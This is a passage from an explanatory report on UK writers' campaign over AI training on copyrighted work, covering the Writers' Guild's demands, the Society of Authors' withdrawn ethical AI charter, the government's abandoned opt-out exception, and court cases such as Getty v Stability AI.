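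Some cases are much easier. If the output repeats a passage from the drama, a text search can find it. If the company fine-tuned a model on one writer's scripts, or put the scripts into the prompt, it already knows whom to credit. Rules limited to these cases seem feasible. For a general chatbot, a developer could credit everyone in the training set, but viewers would learn almost nothing from the list. Writers might not want the credit, since their names would appear on work they hadn't written or approved.

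### The regulator and the right to bring a claim

The Guild wanted the new regulator to cover "all future and previous AI development work", because rules that applied only to future models would not help writers whose work had already been used to train existing ones. A regulator could order a developer to disclose past training data or pay for it. Removing writers' work from a finished model would be harder, and the only certain method is to retrain the model without it.

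Covering past work might not require a retrospective law, because a developer that copied the scripts in Britain without permission or an exception may already have infringed copyright. But copyright is territorial, so American law generally governs copying on American servers. A British regulator might find it easier to demand disclosure as a condition of selling a model in Britain than to punish copying in California.

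The Guild also asked for affordable ways to bring a claim. England already has a small claims track for intellectual property disputes worth up to £10,000, which people can use without a lawyer, and a claim at the prices above would fall well within that limit. The drama's writer would still have to prove that the developer copied the scripts, which is very difficult without a log. The 2015 contract is also an obstacle, because a writer who has assigned the copyright generally cannot sue for infringement. That right belongs to the production company, which may prefer to sell the developer a licence.

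A class action would spread the cost, as it did for the authors who sued Anthropic. English courts have no equally convenient way for one author to bring a copyright claim on behalf of everyone who has not opted out, so lower court fees alone would not meet the Guild's demand. Parliament could let a union or collecting society sue for its members, or let writers enforce a right to payment that they keep even after assigning their copyright.

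### Licensing or refusal

All this assumes that writers would accept AI on the right terms, and many would. In a poll of 1,000 artists cited by the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, 84% said they would be willing to sign up to a licence for AI training. These were visual artists, but a large majority of respondents to the ALCS survey also said they would join a scheme that secured payment for training, though many were unsure about supporting a licence. In its 2023 statement, the Guild also accepted AI conditionally by supporting its "ethical" use.

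Three years later, the word "ethical" caused trouble for the Society of Authors. On 14 October 2026 the Society launched its *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026), a voluntary code for publishers, agents, producers and other organisations. It wrote the charter with the Creators' Rights Alliance and authors' organisations in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Davis (2026), in *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter*, named Kazuo Ishiguro and Tracy Chevalier among the supporters. Signatories would seek consent before training a model on a creator's work, publish a policy on their use of AI, and disclose AI-generated content where it formed a material part of a work. Where they had a viable choice, they would favour developers who license their training data.

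Members objected at once. Ganley (2026), the Society's chief executive, apologised in *CEO Blog* the next day for failing to communicate the charter's purpose and wrote that "there can never be any truly ethical use of generative AI". Ganley gave three reasons: developers had trained their models on copyright works without permission or payment, the technology damages the environment, and it harms disempowered communities. Ganley also argued that publishers were already using AI "in the shadows" and that a charter would bring that use into the open. This is a reasonable case for disclosure, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "ethical" in the charter's title. The Society of Authors' *AI Charter feedback form* (2026) later gave removing the word as an example of a possible change.

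The Society withdrew on 21 October, a week after the launch. In an update on the *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries*, Davis (2026) said the Society wanted time to listen to members and would discuss next steps at its annual meeting on 19 November. The Bookseller's *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash* (2026) linked the decision to the backlash.

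The Guild was not among the seven signatories that the Society listed in mid-October. It belongs to the Creators' Rights Alliance, so it may have contributed indirectly to the drafting, but there is no sign that it endorsed the text. Its absence from the list does not show that it objected, since the American Authors Guild had helped to create the charter and was not listed either.

Writers on both sides of the argument want developers to ask permission and pay, but they disagree about whether that would be enough. Those who favour licensing object to developers taking work without consent, which permission and a fair fee would put right. Those who refuse generative AI altogether also object to its environmental damage and the loss of work, which a licence would not prevent. Some may also think $2,500 is too little for helping to build a competitor, though one writer's refusal hardly weakens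 a model trained on millions of other works, and that writer loses the fee and still faces the competition.

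## Permission or opt-out: the dispute with the government

In December 2024, seventeen months after the Guild asked it to rule out a commercial copyright exception, the government proposed one. Its consultation ran until 25 February 2025 and set out four options:

- Option 0: leave copyright law as it is.
- Option 1: strengthen copyright so that developers need a licence in all cases.
- Option 2: allow data mining for any purpose, with no opt-out.
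- Option 3: allow data mining for any purpose unless the rights holder has opted out, and require more transparency from developers.

The government preferred option 3, a copyright exception that would have let rights holders opt out, unlike its abandoned 2022 plan. Both exceptions would have covered commercial AI training, but only on works the developer could lawfully access.

### The case for an exception

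The government argued that developers and rights holders disagreed about what the law allowed, and that this uncertainty discouraged investment in AI and made it harder for creators to control their work. OpenAI made the investment argument more forcefully. It said that fair use, the flexible American defence to copyright claims, was among the reasons it could invest in the United States, and that a similarly clear rule would give companies the certainty they need before spending billions in Britain. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Google's submission, which described generative models as "not databases or information retrieval systems" but networks that store "learned relationships" between tokens. Copyright protects a writer's expression, not the facts or ideas in a work, so if a model keeps only patterns, a developer can argue that it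 contains nothing the writer owns. Training still involves making copies, which an exception would permit.

UK copyright law also applies only to copying done in the UK, and large developers told the government that they train their main models elsewhere, usually in the United States. A strict British rule would therefore earn writers nothing from those companies. It would mostly affect firms that can't easily move, such as a start-up in Leeds adapting an existing model for British customers. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, argued that developers would train on British works whether or not the owners opted out, and "the only difference will be the UK will not see the economic upside".

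The best argument to writers for Option 3 was that it would give them more control in practice, by replacing a right they can barely use with a weaker one that works. The writer of the 2015 television drama may have a right to refuse permission, but probably doesn't know which developers copied the scripts and can't do much about it. Option 3 would have given rights holders a recognised way to opt out and required developers to disclose more about what they used.

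Data mining also has uses that don't compete with scriptwriters. The BioIndustry Association, which represents life sciences companies, wanted the same right to analyse lawfully acquired information whether a person or a machine reads it. Such uses are a good reason to permit some mining, but they don't require an exception wide enough to cover a model that writes television drama.

### How the responses divided

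The government received 11,520 responses. Option 1 was supported by 81% of respondents and option 0 by another 10%, so about nine in ten opposed any broad new exception. Only 3% chose the government's preferred option, and even fewer chose option 2. Many supporters of option 1 were happy with existing copyright law and mainly wanted help enforcing it.

These figures don't measure public opinion, because most responses reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries, and many people repeated or adapted template letters from campaigning organisations. Still, the responses showed the government that its compromise had little support. Several large developers also disliked option 3 and wanted option 2. Anthropic said a broad exception would provide legal certainty and improve AI safety and competition. Google supported a modified version of option 3, alongside a separate exception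 for research. The trade body techUK reported that some of its members saw option 3 as the "minimum bar necessary" to keep Britain competitive.

The Guild opposed the exception in its response, and Sandi Toksvig, its President at the time, supported its case in a public statement. The Guild argued that the law already required permission and that developers were ignoring this requirement. An opt-out would leave writers responsible for stopping developers from using their work, which they can't do when nobody discloses the use.

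### Whether an opt-out can work

The usual way to keep software off a website is a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) that the owner wants to exclude. Only the website's owner can edit the file, and a crawler can ignore it. If the 2015 drama's dialogue is on a stranger's subtitle website, the writer can't add anything to that site's robots.txt, and a notice on the writer's own website won't protect that copy.

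Rights holders therefore wanted an opt-out to apply to every copy of a work. Developers preferred signals attached to a particular location, which their crawlers could read when collecting data. OpenAI warned that if owners could opt out at any time, each new training run would need another legal review. This is a fair objection, but the developers' version would leave the drama's writer with almost no control.

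The combined effect depends on how many owners want to opt out and how many succeed. If 80% want to and nine in ten of those succeed, developers can use only 28% of all works under the exception and will probably train elsewhere. If only two in ten succeed, developers can use 84%, and option 3 becomes much like option 2. The UK government described both possibilities and could not say which was more likely.

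Individual writers would probably find opting out harder than a large publisher would. The Creators' Rights Alliance called the process "significantly burdensome" for individuals and "impossible" for people with many works. It is also unclear what happens if one writer on a jointly written series opts out and the others don't.

The Guild's point about disclosure is weaker, since option 3 included transparency measures. But disclosure after training comes too late to keep a script out of that model, and a summary as general as the EU's might not mention the drama at all. The Guild was also right that transparency doesn't depend on an exception, because Parliament could require disclosure without removing the need for permission.

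The territorial limits of British copyright law also weaken the government's case. If a British licensing rule doesn't apply to training in California, a British opt-out doesn't either. Option 3 could have given writers more control over training in Britain, but most of the training they complained about happens elsewhere.

### What UK law now says

The Guild's reading is mostly right for copying inside the UK, since the research exception doesn't cover commercial work. Some developers rely on another exception, for temporary copies, but it covers only copies that are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technical process and have no economic significance of their own. A stored training set would be unlikely to meet those conditions.

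It is much less clear that developers are breaking British law when they train abroad. *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the first British ruling on copyright and AI training, left much of this unsettled. The picture agency Getty sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion over the use of Getty's photographs. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty dropped a key part of its claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The judge later added wording to the court order clarifying that the court had not ruled on that part, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

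Getty's remaining copyright claim was about importing the AI model Stable Diffusion into the UK. British law treats an imported article as an "infringing copy" if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. An importer who knows this, or has reason to, can be liable. On 4 November 2025 the High Court accepted that an AI model could count as an article even though it is intangible. But it held that an infringing copy must contain or reproduce a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion did not.

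Getty argues on appeal that the model need not contain a copy to be an infringing copy, because developers copied the photographs while making it. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that the judge gave permission to appeal in December, finding the question "both novel and important". Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, and the law firm Pinsent Masons previewed the hearing in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A win for Getty would help writers whose work developers copied abroad, since many imported models could then be infringing copies. It might not help against a chatbot that runs entirely on American servers, because nobody imports the model.

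Even under the High Court's reading, a writer might have a stronger case than a photographer. The Publishers Association gave the government evidence of a model reproducing text from a Harry Potter novel word for word. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's model had memorised song lyrics, since it could output them. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that in a later Munich case, against the music generator Suno, the court compared a model to an MP3 file, which also loses detail but still holds a copy of the song. The court also applied the American fair use test itself and found that training in the United States had infringed copyright. These rulings don't bind British judges, but they show that the High Court's view of what a model contains isn't the only plausible one.

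Proving any of this is expensive. In a response published by the International Publishers Association, rights holders pointed out that Getty had spent millions pursuing a single developer, with no transparency rules to help it. Neither a scriptwriter nor the Guild could afford that, so the Guild's argument for disclosure is stronger here than its claim that the law is clear.

### Whether licensing would drive developers away

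Since the largest models are already trained abroad, a licensing rule limited to Britain can't drive away much of that work. It could discourage new investment, or hurt smaller companies that adapt models here. But it isn't clear that a copyright exception would attract the large developers. They also consider energy prices, computing facilities and other regulation, and the UK government concluded that an opt-out exception "may not be decisive" for many of them. Singapore allows commercial data mining with no opt-out, yet far more of the leading models are trained in the United States, where the law is still in dispute.

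The government published an economic impact assessment of the four options alongside its March 2026 report. There it called the evidence on how copyright affects AI development in Britain "limited and uncertain". It didn't know how much investment reform would attract, how much the country would gain from that investment, or how a broad exception would affect the licensing market. This undercuts confident forecasts from either side, but it is a bigger problem for those who want to change the law, because they are asking writers to accept a definite loss of rights in return for an uncertain benefit.

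Some rights holders wanted a stricter rule under which any model sold in Britain would have to comply with British copyright law, wherever it was trained. This would deal with training abroad, but it carries a more serious risk because developers might delay models, remove features or leave the British market. The government thought this could harm the many businesses that build on foreign models, and decided not to change the law on those models for now. It had no measure of how likely developers were to leave, and the British market is large enough that many would presumably rather pay something than leave.

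Developers do sign licences when they see a reason to. The Independent Publishers Guild told the consultation that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in active discussions about it. In June 2026 Getty announced a deal with OpenAI, but *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) describes it as a display agreement, so the deal is weak evidence that OpenAI would pay for training. Smaller rights holders had less success. The Association of Independent Music said that "very few smaller AI developers" had approached independent labels.

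The legal advantage of training in America may also be shrinking. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that an AI company's copying of Thomson Reuters material for training data was not fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). The company had built a legal research tool that competed with Thomson Reuters' own, so the decision may not extend to general chatbots. Another American judge had accepted fair use for training on lawfully bought books. But if more courts follow the appeals court, developers will have less to gain by training in America instead of Britain.

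### How the opt-out lost its place

In April 2025 the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee urged the government to abandon the opt-out and require licensing in all cases. Ministers were meanwhile trying to pass a data bill, and members of the House of Lords used it to press for transparency from AI developers. The two Houses sent the bill back and forth until they reached a compromise, described in Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026). The government would publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI by 18 March 2026, but developers would have no duty to disclose anything.

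In September 2025 the Guild signed an open letter calling for stronger protection of creators' work from AI developers. The government published its report on the last permitted day, saying that a broad copyright exception with an opt-out was no longer its preferred way forward. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government "no longer has a preferred option", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026).

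The next day, in comments that Advanced Television published, Peers welcomed the government's retreat as "a win for collective action". Peers said that Guild members had seen "industrial-scale theft of their work", that "Big Tech" was flouting a robust copyright system, and that writers needed certainty about the protection of their work "as a matter of urgency".

"Theft" is a political description, since no British court has found that training a model on writers' work broke the law. The claim of a collective win has more support, because the government cited the strength of feeling in the consultation as one reason for its decision, along with gaps in the evidence and fast-moving developments abroad. But ministers had also dropped the 2022 plan under pressure, and a version of it came back less than two years later. The law firm Osborne Clarke noted that no option had been ruled out. The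 government was still considering narrower exceptions, such as one for scientific research, which could exclude models whose output competes with the works they were trained on. An exception like that would threaten Guild members much less than option 3.

The government named four areas for further work, which Hogan Lovells lists as digital replicas, labelling, creator control and transparency, and independent creatives. It also proposed ending copyright protection for computer-generated works that have no human author. This could indirectly help scriptwriters, because a producer who films an entirely AI-written script would have no copyright in the script and so would have a commercial reason to hire a writer.

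In May 2026 the government confirmed its change of position in a reply to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, said the opt-out would have been "unworkable", in a statement reposted by Currier (2026) in *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*. But at a meeting of freelance journalists in Parliament on 8 June, the MP John McDonnell said "We're not getting very far in terms of firm legislative commitments", according to The Freelance's *ʻNo means no’* (2026).

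### The Guild's campaign in late 2026

By September the Guild was pressing a new Prime Minister. Its President was now Jack Thorne, co-creator of the Netflix drama *Adolescence*, who gave a speech called "Authorship in the Age of AI" at London's Southbank Centre. Thorne said the government was "staring at AI with eyes wider than Bugs Bunny", as Woodley (2026) reported in *Writers are facing our moment of enclosure*. The title refers to when English landowners fenced off common land and villagers lost the use of it. The comparison conveys the fear of losing a livelihood, but it fits the copyright dispute awkwardly, because writers are defending private property that developers want to treat as a common resource.

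Thorne also said that some screenwriters were using AI to "cheat" (Piwoński, 2026, *Twórca hitu Netflix nie ma wątpliwości*). This remark complicates the Guild's campaign for labelling, since a rule requiring producers to label AI-written scripts would also expose writers who had passed off AI drafts as their own.

Peers spoke to delegates at the Trades Union Congress in Brighton, held from 13 to 16 September, as the Guild seconded a motion on AI. At the top of the Guild's campaign page was a petition for compulsory disclosure of training data, hosted on Parliament's petitions website. The government replies in writing to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, and 100,000 usually lead to a debate, but neither a reply nor a debate obliges ministers to legislate.

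Other unions used similar language. At the end of November, Equity organised an open letter to the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, whose signatories included Ian McKellen, Olivia Colman and Judi Dench. The News International's *Why are British actors angry over AI companies?* (2026) reported that the letter accused AI companies of "industrial-scale theft of artistic works" and called for rights against abusive digital replicas. Actors may get a new right before writers do, because the government had planned a consultation on replicas for the summer but had no comparable timetable for a law on training data.

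### Where the demands stand in UK law

None of the Guild's main demands had become a new statutory duty on AI developers by late 2026. The table shows the position the government set out in March.

| Demand | UK law | Government position |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Developers need it to copy protected work in Britain unless an exception applies. Foreign law generally governs training abroad. | No broad exception for now; narrower ones still possible |
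| Transparency | Developers have no general duty to disclose the works they used. | Develop best practice with industry, which may inform later legislation |
| Labelling | Nobody has a general duty to label AI-generated content. | Explore best practice with industry |
| Payment | Writers have no separate right to a training fee. Payment depends on licences, contracts or a successful claim. | Leave the licensing market alone for now |
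| Regulator | No regulator has the specific job of overseeing AI training on copyright work. | Consider oversight if it legislates on transparency or related measures |

Transparency seems the most likely of these to change. More than 90% of respondents to the consultation's question on it wanted developers to disclose their sources, and technology companies accepted the principle but resisted work-by-work lists. British writers may also learn something from foreign rules in the meantime. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a high-level description of their training datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted material. Like the EU's summaries, the description need not list individual works.
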